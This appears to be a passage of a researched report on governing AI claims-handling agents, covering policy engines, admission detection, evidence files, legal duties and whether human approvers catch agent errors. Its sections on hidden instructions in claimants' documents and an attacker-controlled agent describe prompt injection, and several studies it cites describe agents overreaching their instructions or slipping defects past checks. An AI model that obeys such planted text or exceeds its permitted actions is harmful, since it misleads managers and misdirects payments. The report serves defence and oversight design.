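Several research groups have tested policy engines on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an agent to change a booking or an order. The agent has the company's written policy, but its tools will often carry out changes that the policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) added four hand-written checks to the airline tasks. The share of tasks completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with a small model and from 61.2% to 71.6% with the stronger GPT-5.2, although the researchers ran the GPT-5.2 test only once. Blocking helped because a forbidden change usually makes the task fail, while an agent whose change is refused can still try something else.

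Writing rules by hand takes time, so Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used an AI model to turn the written policy into rules that ordinary software then enforced. They measured violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules, because a test based on the generated rules would have missed any gaps in them. The table compares their results with those of Sankar and colleagues and those in *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is mostly by Google researchers. *Sapien*'s engine writes a new policy for each task.

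| Test | Forbidden or harmful actions, without → with the engine | Tasks completed, without → with the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, airline | 66.3% → 2.6% of changes broke the policy | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, retail | 30.8% → 6.9% of changes broke the policy | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Sankar and colleagues, airline, retail and telecoms | At least 33 → 0 forbidden calls | 72.7% → 70.9% |
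| Tiffany and colleagues, long office tasks | 100% → 35.4% of attacks were possible | Within 4% of an unrestricted agent |

The engines greatly reduce harmful actions and only slightly reduce completed work. The changes in Yu and colleagues' completion rates could be due to chance, but the airline improvement was statistically significant when an agent had to succeed on two, three or four attempts in a row. Part of the airline result comes from the agent making fewer changes, 116 with the engine and 353 without it. In retail, it made almost as many changes with the engine as without it.

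A policy engine enforces only the rules it contains. More than half of the remaining retail violations fell under two clauses for which Yu and colleagues' system had written no rule. Sankar and colleagues proved mathematically that their engine applies its rules correctly, and it let no forbidden call through. But an AI judge that read the full written policy found a violation in 6.5% of conversations, down from 9.7%. The judge makes mistakes, but it also considered parts of the policy that the engine's rules didn't cover.

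Rules can also block legitimate work. In Yu and colleagues' retail test, the instruction to identify the customer before doing anything else became a rule that blocked the two tools for identifying customers, so no conversation could have continued. Another rule was meant to allow payment requests only for overdue bills, but it blocked requests exactly when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the second mistake by replaying old conversations and finding that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in those that had ended successfully. A claims department can likewise test a new rule on last month's payments before switching it on.

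The engine should also return the reason it refused a call. Agents recovered from 48 refusals when Sankar and colleagues' engine included the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm. They recovered from 34 when it returned only a notice that it had not carried out the call.

Claims agents read documents from people who want money, and those documents could contain hidden instructions to the agent. In a simulated bank, such instructions succeeded in 46.5% of Yu and colleagues' tests without the engine and in none with it. One of the engine's rules blocked most of the attacks without looking for suspicious wording, by allowing payments only to people the user had named or already paid. In 8 of 288 tests, however, the agent sent the money to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed.

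Tiffany and colleagues made the harsher assumption that an attacker already controls the agent completely, and checked whether the policy would still permit the attack. On long office tasks, their engine ruled out 64.6% of attacks, compared with 32.4% for a simple list of permitted tools. The simple list did badly because permitting an agent to use email lets it send any email. Their engine can require the agent to forward only an invoice it has read, and only to the accounts department. But tasks took 679 seconds each with the engine, compared with 548 for an unrestricted agent. Of the attacks that remained possible, 84% depended on meaning, usually that of a file's or message's content, which a fixed rule cannot judge.

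### Finding an admission in ordinary text

Yu and colleagues leave rules about what an agent may say, including whether it may admit fault, outside the scope of their engine. Safety decisions can raise the same problem. An engine can stop an agent from changing a van's status to "available", but if the agent writes "brakes look fine" in the notes, a dispatcher may release the van anyway.

The strongest control is a fixed template. Shlomov and colleagues' system, for example, can replace an agent's answer with the exact approved text. The delivery company's agent could choose from 20 messages, such as an acknowledgement and a request for photographs. Blanks in a template need limits too. If the agent can write anything after "We have received your claim about", it may write "the collision our driver caused", so that blank should accept only a claim number or an item from a fixed list.

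Templates frustrate claimants who have unusual questions. Someone who asks whether to send a hospital bill now or after a second operation may get the same acknowledgement three times. For such questions, the agent can draft a reply that a person reads and approves before it is sent. The person must reject any draft that discusses fault, and write the message personally if the company wants to admit fault. This works well for a company that handles 20 emails a day, but an insurer that handles 10,000 a month would spend about 333 hours a month reading drafts at two minutes each.

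A classifier, software that sorts text into categories, can reduce that work by holding only the emails that seem to contain an admission. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 10,000 emails do. A classifier that catches 95% of admissions and wrongly flags 2% of other emails would have these results:

- it holds 19 admissions and misses 1
- it also holds about 200 harmless emails
- staff read 219 emails, which takes about seven hours, and roughly 1 in 12 contains an admission.

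The insurer could make the classifier stricter. If it then caught 99% of admissions but wrongly flagged 10% of other emails, it would miss about one admission every five months instead of one a month. But staff would have to read about 1,000 emails a month, and only 1 in 50 of those would contain an admission.

The insurer also has to measure the real rates. By the rule of thumb from the brake example, a classifier must catch 300 out of 300 test admissions before the insurer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. At 20 real admissions a month, collecting 300 would take 15 months. Staff could invent some, but they would probably write obvious ones like "this was our fault" more often than "our van should have stopped in time".

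A list of banned words is a poor way to detect admissions of liability. It would flag "we take full responsibility for the delay in replying" but miss a one-word admission such as "Yes". In a demonstration by Shlomov and colleagues, a filter blocked a request to delete every contact in a customer database but missed a reworded version, and only an approval gate stopped the deletion.

An AI model that reads the whole conversation is more likely to interpret "Yes" correctly. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses such a model to check an agent's actions before they change a record. When Yu and colleagues built their own version, agents completed about as many tasks as with fixed rules, but each simulation took 74% longer on average. Results were significantly worse with a weaker checking model. Those tests involved changes to airline bookings, so an insurer would still need to test such a model on admissions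 of liability.

Phone calls leave less time to check what the agent says. If the agent writes each sentence before a second program turns it into speech, a classifier can check the sentence before the caller hears it. But some AI models produce speech directly, and a person can't approve every sentence while the caller waits. It is safest for the agent to use sentences approved in advance, record the caller's account and transfer any question about fault to a handler.

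### Rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Companies that build agents on someone else's AI model must also follow the supplier's usage policy. These policies are mainly conditions of use. A company that breaks them may lose access to the model, but the supplier won't necessarily stop a particular letter or payment that violates the policy. For insurance, law and product safety, the three large American suppliers mostly require human involvement instead of banning AI outright.

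OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires that a qualified person with authority to change the result review certain recommendations before anyone acts on them. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars automated decisions made "without human supervision" in high-risk areas if they materially harm people's rights.

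| Supplier | Insurance | Law | Product safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Human review of high-stakes actions | Human review of high-stakes actions, and a licensed professional's involvement in tailored advice that requires a licence | Human review of high-stakes actions involving "product safety components" |
| Anthropic | Qualified review of claim outcomes, except payments wholly in the claimant's favour | Qualified review of advice to individuals and of recommended outcomes in legal disputes | No general category, but a person must be able to stop dangerous equipment that a model controls |
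| Google | Human supervision of harmful decisions | Human supervision of harmful decisions | Not named |

Under Anthropic's policy, an agent could pay the $18,400 claim in full without review, where the law permits. An offer of $14,000 would need review by a qualified person, because Anthropic does not count a reduced amount as wholly favourable. Google's rule also exempts favourable decisions. OpenAI lists no such exception, but its rule covers only steps that materially affect someone's interests, so a $20 refund probably falls outside it. Google's term "supervision" is the loosest wording, since a manager could arguably supervise an agent without reading each refusal.

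Anthropic used to apply its requirements only when consumers saw the model's output, according to its *Usage policy update*. The current policy has no such limit, although it exempts internal research, summaries and drafts that are not the final recommendation. The delivery company's agent can therefore assemble an evidence file without a qualified reviewer, but a person has to review its recommendation to refuse the claim.

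Outright bans apply to other subjects. Anthropic, for example, does not allow its models to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, even with human review.

None of the three policies specifically mentions admitting fault on a company's behalf. An email saying "our driver braked too late" may fall outside Anthropic's requirements because it gives the other driver no legal advice and doesn't necessarily decide the claim. Marking a van as available may also fall outside Anthropic's rules on physical actions, because an employee drives the van, not the model. OpenAI's rule is more likely to apply to the van because it covers steps that materially affect a person's safety. The delivery company therefore needs its own prohibitions on both actions, especially if it might change suppliers.

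## How does an agent that gathers evidence shape the decision?

An agent that is not allowed to decide who caused the van accident can still influence the decision, because the manager learns about the accident mainly from the evidence file the agent compiles. The agent chooses which records to request, what to leave out, how to summarise the rest and when to stop looking. The company can't simply add these choices to its prohibited-action list, since making them is the job it gave the agent.

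Some of the agent's choices leave no trace in the file. Suppose a shop near the crash has a security camera that overwrites its video after 14 days. If the agent doesn't ask for the video in time, the manager will never find out what it showed, and may not know that the camera exists. The agent may also find the overdue brake inspection on the first day, treat it as the explanation, and never look for a witness.

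### Two accurate files on one crash

Suppose the dashcam video shows the other driver pulling out of a parking space in front of the van. According to the vehicle data, the van was travelling at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone. Its driver braked 1.5 seconds after the car pulled out, and the van hit the car 1.2 seconds later, at 14 mph. An agent could describe the crash in either of these ways without writing anything false:

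| File A | File B |
|---|---|
| The van was travelling above the speed limit. | The van had slowed to 14 mph when it hit the car. |
| Its driver did not brake for 1.5 seconds. | Its driver braked within 1.5 seconds. |
| Its brake inspection was overdue. | Its last brake inspection found no defects. |
| A cyclist said the van was "going pretty fast". | A shopkeeper said the car "just pulled out". |

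A manager who reads only File A will probably blame the company's driver and pay the $18,400, while one who reads only File B may blame the other driver and refuse the claim. A manager who reads both might decide the drivers were equally at fault, which in many American states would halve the payment to $9,200.

Checking each sentence against its source would not reveal the problem, because every sentence is correct. The two lines about braking report the same fact, but "did not brake for" makes the driver sound slow, although 1.5 seconds is a fairly ordinary reaction time for an unexpected hazard. Even the independent analysis in Florida's failed bill would start from the same file.

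The agent can produce a one-sided file without favouring either side. It can easily search the company's maintenance records but not the other driver's, so a diligent search will turn up more of the company's failings. An agent rewarded for low payments might instead produce a file that favours the company.

### How accurate are summaries and conclusions?

An agent may misunderstand a file even when the file is complete. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six AI models on 3,780 synthetic claims for car, property and health insurance. The models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. They made the right decision on 76% to 87% of car claims. Claims experts who judged a sample of the cases got 97% of the decisions right.

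The comparison favours the experts somewhat. They had the text of the insurance rules, while the models decided on payment in a separate request without them. Most of the six were also smaller, cheaper models. Real claim files may be harder, though, because they contain gaps and contradictions that the synthetic ones lacked.

All six models did worst at working out what had happened and what caused it, with 70% to 76% of these judgements correct. The experts did best at this, with 98% correct. The models' weakness here matters for the delivery company because the main dispute is over what caused the crash.

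In 48% to 67% of all cases, a model made the right payment decision but misjudged at least one of the rules. A manager who only checks whether $18,400 seems reasonable would miss this kind of error, which might matter more on the next claim.

The researchers also changed individual facts in the files. When a change should have reversed one of the intermediate conclusions, models that had been right about the original file failed to reach the new conclusion 29% to 40% of the time. The models read each version from scratch, so their earlier answers can't explain the failures. If a mechanic reports that the van's brakes passed an inspection the day before the crash, the manager should check the agent's conclusions again, even if the new report appears in the file.

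Published error rates for medical summaries, which resemble the records in an injury claim, vary widely. *CARE* (2026) cites studies that put omissions anywhere from 3% to 47% and invented statements from 1% to 42%, partly because researchers count different things. The 42% is the share of summaries with at least one invented statement. If each sentence had a 2% chance of being invented, about 40% of 25-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

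Omissions are harder to catch than made-up statements because nothing in the text prompts a reader to check for them. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested software that compares AI-written summaries of hospital stays with the patient's records and lists the ten most likely omissions. Two clinicians reviewed the lists for 25 summaries, and both confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of them. When the researchers had an AI model propose the omissions instead, both clinicians confirmed at least one in only 12 of the summaries. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls this weakness of AI checkers "omission blindness".

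The clinicians often disagreed about what mattered. Of the software's 250 suggestions, 141 seemed meaningful to at least one clinician, but only 71 to both. A company can reduce this uncertainty by listing what every summary must cover, such as whether the records show earlier injuries to the same part of the body.

### How accurate are agents at reading images?

Car damage is a difficult test because scratches are small and look like reflections. Hogale, Pai and Ravi (2026), in *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment*, had an AI model write damage reports and counted those that described damage the car did not have, or put it in the wrong place:

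| What the model received | Reports with unsupported damage |
|---|---|
| Only the claimant's description | 92 of 100 |
| Only the photograph | 78 of 100 |
| The photograph, with the damage outlined, and a written list of the damage | 31 of 100 |

In the last test, people had drawn and checked the outlines that showed the model where to look, and it still made mistakes in almost a third of its reports. It was a small model that a company can run on its own computers, and larger ones may do much better. But the first row shows a risk with any agent that writes a damage report before it has seen the car, because the report may simply elaborate on the claimant's story.

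The best models also make visual mistakes, though less often. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, asked 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Individual people, who answered a quarter of the questions, got 91% right.

The models' consistency was less impressive. Kelly and colleagues arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and measured how often a model answered every variant correctly on four tries each. The five best models averaged 86%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. These figures don't predict error rates on claims, because the researchers chose questions that some model had already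 got wrong. Still, a company that tests its agent on one photograph of a dented door can't assume that the agent will read a slightly different photograph correctly.

Having a second model check the first may help less than it seems. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. The most common cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue. On tasks where at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failing models did so for the same reason. If one model overlooks the car's indicator light in the dashcam video, another may well overlook it too.

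### What should an evidence file contain?

A good evidence file lets the manager check each statement and see what is missing. PwC's *Harnessing AI for claims administration* (2026) recommends comparing extracted data with the source documents and having people review samples. PwC sells help with such systems, but the advice is sensible and cheap to follow if each statement links to its source. For the van crash, part of the file could look like this:

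| Entry | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The van was travelling at 33 mph when its driver braked | Fact | Vehicle data, downloaded June 3 at 10:42 |
| The car "just pulled out" | Witness's account | Recorded call with the shopkeeper, June 4 at 15:10 |
| The van was "going pretty fast" | Witness's account | Cyclist's email, June 5 at 09:25 |
| At 30 mph, the van would have stopped about 6 feet short of the car | Inference | Calculated from the vehicle data and the dashcam video |
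| Video from the shop's camera | Missing | Requested June 4; the shop deletes it on June 16 |

The inference that the van's speed caused the crash could decide the claim, so the manager needs to see what it depends on. The van covered about 114 feet between the moment the car pulled out and the collision. At the 30 mph speed limit, with the same reaction time and braking, it would have needed about 108 feet to stop, so it would have stopped in time. But if the van's speed readings were 2 mph too high, it covered only about 106 feet and would have hit the car even at the speed limit. An agent that listed the inference as a fact would hide this uncertainty.

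The file should keep an unaltered copy of every original. If the agent brightens a dark video or sharpens a blurred photograph, it should save the result separately, because some AI tools sharpen an image by adding plausible detail that was not in the original. The company can also store a hash of each original when the agent collects it, and use the hash later to show that nobody has changed the original since then, though not that it was unaltered before collection.

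Links to evidence also need checking, but a manager who sees one beside every sentence may assume that someone has already checked them. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers a question about an image correctly but points to the wrong part of the image as evidence.

The company can list the sources the agent must try before closing a file, such as both drivers, any witnesses, nearby cameras and the repair shop, so that it doesn't finish too early. The agent should record each search, including those that found nothing, and the best evidence against its own provisional conclusion. It shouldn't aim for an equal number of points for each driver, because five weak points can make a poor case look as good as a strong one.

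### Should the agent recommend an outcome?

The agent can influence the manager through the file even if it recommends nothing. An open recommendation is easier to check, because the manager can compare it with the evidence and the company can later count how often the agent was right. Recommendations also save time on simple claims. But people may defer to them, and under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, a recommendation that managers nearly always follow may itself count as the decision.

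The company can reduce the agent's influence by showing its recommendation last. The manager reads the evidence, writes down a provisional figure of, say, $12,000, and only then learns that the agent recommends $18,400. The manager has to think about why the figures differ, and the company gets a record of how often managers change their minds. This is worth the time for refusals and injury settlements but not for a $300 towing bill. It can't correct a one-sided file, because the manager and the agent both rely on the same evidence.

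On fault, the agent could list the disagreements and what would resolve them, without choosing a side. The manager can then send someone to ask the shop for its video. The agent should also leave out any opinion on whether the van's brakes are safe.

### Forged photographs and documents

Claimants could always exaggerate damage, but AI has made convincing fake photographs and invoices easy to produce. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 American judges surveyed had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake. The survey doesn't measure how many forgeries there are, because unnoticed forgeries go unchallenged and most claims never reach a judge.

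*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material and a person was indicted for something that never happened. Nobody has established that the informant used AI. The fabrication became public in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice, and the public record does not suggest that a forensic examination caught it.

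Checking where a photograph came from is safer than judging how it looks. The company can ask the other driver for the original file, compare the damage with the dashcam video, inspect the car, and call the garage on a number it has found itself. Detection software can help choose which photographs to check. If 1% of photographs are forged, and the software catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones, about 85% of the flagged photographs will be genuine. A flag should therefore lead to an inspection, never directly to a refusal or an accusation of fraud.

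The company may also have to defend its own evidence, because the other driver could claim that the dashcam video is fake. The Canadian Judicial Council issued guidance on both problems in October 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). According to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), the council tells judges not to accept such a claim merely because deepfake technology exists, but not to dismiss it without considering it either. One Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. The delivery company would be in a good position if it could show who had held the video since the crash, and when.

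### Text meant to steer the agent

A company should assume that its agent will sometimes obey instructions hidden in a submitted document, for example to approve the claim or ignore an unfavourable medical record.

The main defence is to give the agent that reads submitted documents no power to pay. It has no tools for payments or email, and can only fill in fixed fields, such as the invoice number, date and amount. A second agent prepares the payment from those fields and never sees the documents. Even if a document takes complete control of the reading agent, that agent cannot send money.

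The separation fails if the fields accept free text. The reading agent could copy an instruction into a "comments" field, and the paying agent would read it. The fields should accept only a date, a number or an item from a list, like the blanks in a message template.

A manipulated reading agent can still mislead people. It could enter $12,000 for a $2,000 hospital bill, or describe a minor injury as severe, and the manager might approve the claim on that basis. The manager therefore needs to open the original bill, at least for larger claims.

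### The duty to investigate

American insurers can't refuse a claim just because their AI agent found no support for it. The NAIC's model law on unfair claims practices prohibits refusing to pay "without conducting a reasonable investigation based upon all available information". The law firm McGuireWoods, writing for policyholders, argues that software may help organise the evidence but that the duty to investigate stays with the insurer.

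Agents may change what courts consider reasonable. Twenty years ago, an insurer could argue that a claims handler had no time to contact every shop on the street. An insurer whose agent can email 12 shops in a minute will find that harder to argue. The model law doesn't cover the delivery company, but the company's insurance policy may impose a similar duty.

In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, attorneys at Cohen Ziffer advise policyholders to ask for the data that insurers used to train their AI tools, because software designed to optimise payouts may help prove that an insurer acted in bad faith. An insurer would also find it hard to explain in court why it told an agent to "look for reasons to reduce this claim".

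### What must the company keep?

In the United States, a company generally has to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be the day of the crash if someone is injured. If the company loses electronic evidence it should have kept and cannot replace it, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The penalties are harsher if the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

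A company may lose the logs of an agent's activity without anyone deciding to delete them. *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny* (Robinson, 2026) describes a Microsoft feature that gives AI agents their own identities, so a company's logs show which agent requested access, not just which employee was running it. The sign-in and audit logs expire after 7 to 30 days unless the company sends them elsewhere. If the other driver's lawyer first writes two months after the crash, the company may no longer be able to show which records its agent opened.

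The company should therefore keep the originals, the agent's instructions and searches, its first draft, and the version the manager approved. Laws on police reports offer a useful model. Some American police officers use AI to draft reports from body-camera recordings, and a California law in force since January 2026 requires:

- a notice on each page that AI helped to write the report
- the officer's signature, confirming that the officer has reviewed the report and that its facts are true
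- the first AI draft, kept for as long as the final report
- a record of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on.

Utah's 2025 law is simpler, requiring a disclaimer and the author's certification that they have checked the report for accuracy. Both laws make clear who is responsible for the text, but California's also lets a defence lawyer see what the officer changed between the draft and the final report. Axon, which sells a widely used drafting tool, had designed it not to store the original drafts.

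These laws fit claims files imperfectly because a police drafting tool usually starts from an existing recording, while a claims agent decides what to collect. An officer can truthfully sign that every fact in a report is correct even if the report omits an important one, and a manager could do the same with File A. A claims manager's signature would mean more if it also covered the list of missing items and the searches the agent had made.

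### Must the company disclose the agent's note?

Suppose the agent writes "our driver was at fault" in its internal notes, and the other driver sues. Before an American trial, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The company would have to hand over the note unless a legal protection covered it. Herrick's *Navigating Litigation Privilege Risk in the Age of AI* (2026) predicts that demands for AI inputs and outputs will become as routine as demands for emails.

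Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of getting legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. On February 10, 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results on whether these protections covered material people had generated with public AI tools.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff refused to protect 31 documents that recorded a criminal defendant's conversations with the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude. MoFo's *Privilege in the Age of AI* explains that the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality under the tool's terms, and that no lawyer had told him to use it. Debevoise's *SDNY Rules AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026) reports that Rakoff also found that the documents did not reflect the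 defence lawyers' strategy.

According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti held in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that the work-product doctrine protected material generated with ChatGPT. The plaintiff was representing herself in a civil case, so she had no lawyer to direct her work.

The delivery company would probably have to disclose the note. Its agent writes one after every accident, whether or not anyone threatens to sue, so the notes look like ordinary business records. The company would have a better argument if its lawyer had asked for the analysis after receiving a letter from the other driver's lawyer, and if the agent had run on a system whose terms required confidentiality. Sending the lawyer a copy of every file would not have the same effect. Even if the note is protected, that protection does not cover the underlying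 facts, including the van's speed and the overdue inspection.

The company should let its agent record unfavourable facts, because the manager needs them to settle the claim fairly and to keep an unsafe van off the road. The agent should record the speed, the braking time and the inspection date, but not write a conclusion about fault. If it has already written one, the company must not delete it once it expects a lawsuit.

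### Can a court use the agent's analysis?

If the company tried to use its agent's analysis to show that the other driver caused the crash, a court would have to decide whether the analysis was reliable. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert who relies on an AI system must meet the reliability standard in Rule 702. It is less clear which standard applies if the claims handler, who knows nothing about how the system works, presents its output instead.

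Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap, but the committee that drafts the evidence rules decided in May 2026 not to move it forward, as its chair explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). A revised draft would ordinarily require a party offering AI evidence without an expert witness to provide one to explain how the system reliably produced it. A court could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. An expert could easily cost too much for a dispute over $18,400.

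Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the main objections to the original proposal. A trial lawyers' association feared it would make ordinary evidence such as surveillance video harder to use. Others warned that the cost of experts would favour wealthy parties, and the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered the problem. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials have since been "inching toward mothballing" the project.

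The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes treating AI statements as hearsay, as summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He points out that no rule squarely prevents a witness from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Furman's committee thought the hearsay rule was a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin replies that hearsay law already has a good framework for deciding which statements courts should admit.

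Bellin's approach could leave the delivery company worse off than the other driver. A court might exclude the agent's conclusions as hearsay when the company offers them, but admit "our driver was at fault" against the company under the exception for an opposing party's statements. The company can use the original evidence instead of the agent's conclusions by showing the dashcam video, calling the shopkeeper as a witness, and having a mechanic testify about the brakes.

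## Do human approvers catch the agent's mistakes?

Human approval prevents an agent's mistake only if the approver notices it. Two lawsuits accuse American health insurers of using software to deny claims that doctors reviewed in name only. No court has yet decided whether either accusation is true. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors and counted how many of them people found.

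### The Cigna lawsuit

Cigna uses a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to check whether a patient's diagnosis justifies the treatment on a claim. In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

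At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. If the 1.2-second figure is right, the doctors cannot have read most of the patients' files. The denials may still have been right, because some mismatches between a test and a diagnosis may be obvious at a glance.

Cigna calls the report "misleading and inflammatory". The company says PxDx is a simple way to speed up payment for common, low-cost treatments and is not powered by AI or an algorithm. It also says that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna denies a claim. Its chief executive told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial", according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. Even if PxDx is ordinary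 software, there is still the question of whether the people who approve its results catch its mistakes.

In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the lawsuit, including claims by three patients whose denials had not gone through PxDx, but let other parts continue. The patients' health plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' control over PxDx met that requirement. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling only on whether the patients had alleged enough to proceed, not on whether the allegations were true.

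By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the remaining plaintiffs to ask to represent other patients in a class action. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027.

### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

The second lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The families of two patients who had died sued in 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool to wrongly refuse care after hospital stays, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. When the families asked who had developed the tool, the company objected that the question rested on the "faulty premise" that it does. The families' contract claims survived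 because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions.

In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether it had designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions, and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. A stricter policy set by people could also have caused that increase. The families must request class status by December 31, 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

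The families' complaint alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The win rate covers only appealed denials, so it doesn't support the claim in some accounts that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time. For example, if UnitedHealth issued 100,000 denials, 200 patients appealed and 180 of them won, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% (if the other 99,800 denials were all correct) to 99.98% (if they were all wrong).

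Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all denials. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal. An appeal may also succeed because of a medical record that the first reviewer never had. To find the error rate, independent doctors would have to review a few hundred denials picked at random, whether or not the patients appealed.

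### How many planted errors do people catch?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of the recent experiments. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. In each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured.

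Other experiments used errors that were harder to see. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user has told an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", and the agent asks to send a file called report.csv. The request looks harmless, but the agent has already filled the file with raw invoice data. One group of volunteers saw only a short description of each request, and a second could read a log of everything the agent had done. A third group saw the log's facts rearranged to show what the request would cause.

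In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who did not work in software supervise an agent through an imaginary day of emails and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people code from an agent and asked them to hand it over once they were satisfied. Some of the code passed the standard checks but had a hidden defect.

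| Experiment | What people saw | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command among ordinary ones | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with a hidden defect | 39% (28 of 71) |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description of the request | 45% |
| Yan | A plain description of every action | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The full log | 67.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, rearranged | 76% |

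The percentages aren't directly comparable, because some errors were much easier to spot than others. But even the best group missed about a quarter of the errors, and it rejected 14% of the legitimate requests. A claims manager who did equally well with an agent that got 20 of 1,000 proposals wrong would catch about 15 of the wrong ones and reject about 139 good ones. A real manager might well do worse at catching errors, because half of the requests in the experiment were bad, which gave the volunteers a reason to stay suspicious.

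Anthropic also compared an automated check with its human testers. The check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the check had let through, so combining the two would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the check. The testers were also working in a practice environment where they had little to lose. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real work, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

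People who miss errors often don't know it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a clearer display of an agent's work and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. So a company can't learn much by asking its approvers whether they are checking carefully.

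Data from everyday use supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so a perfectly attentive user might also approve nearly all of them.

### When the AI gives wrong advice

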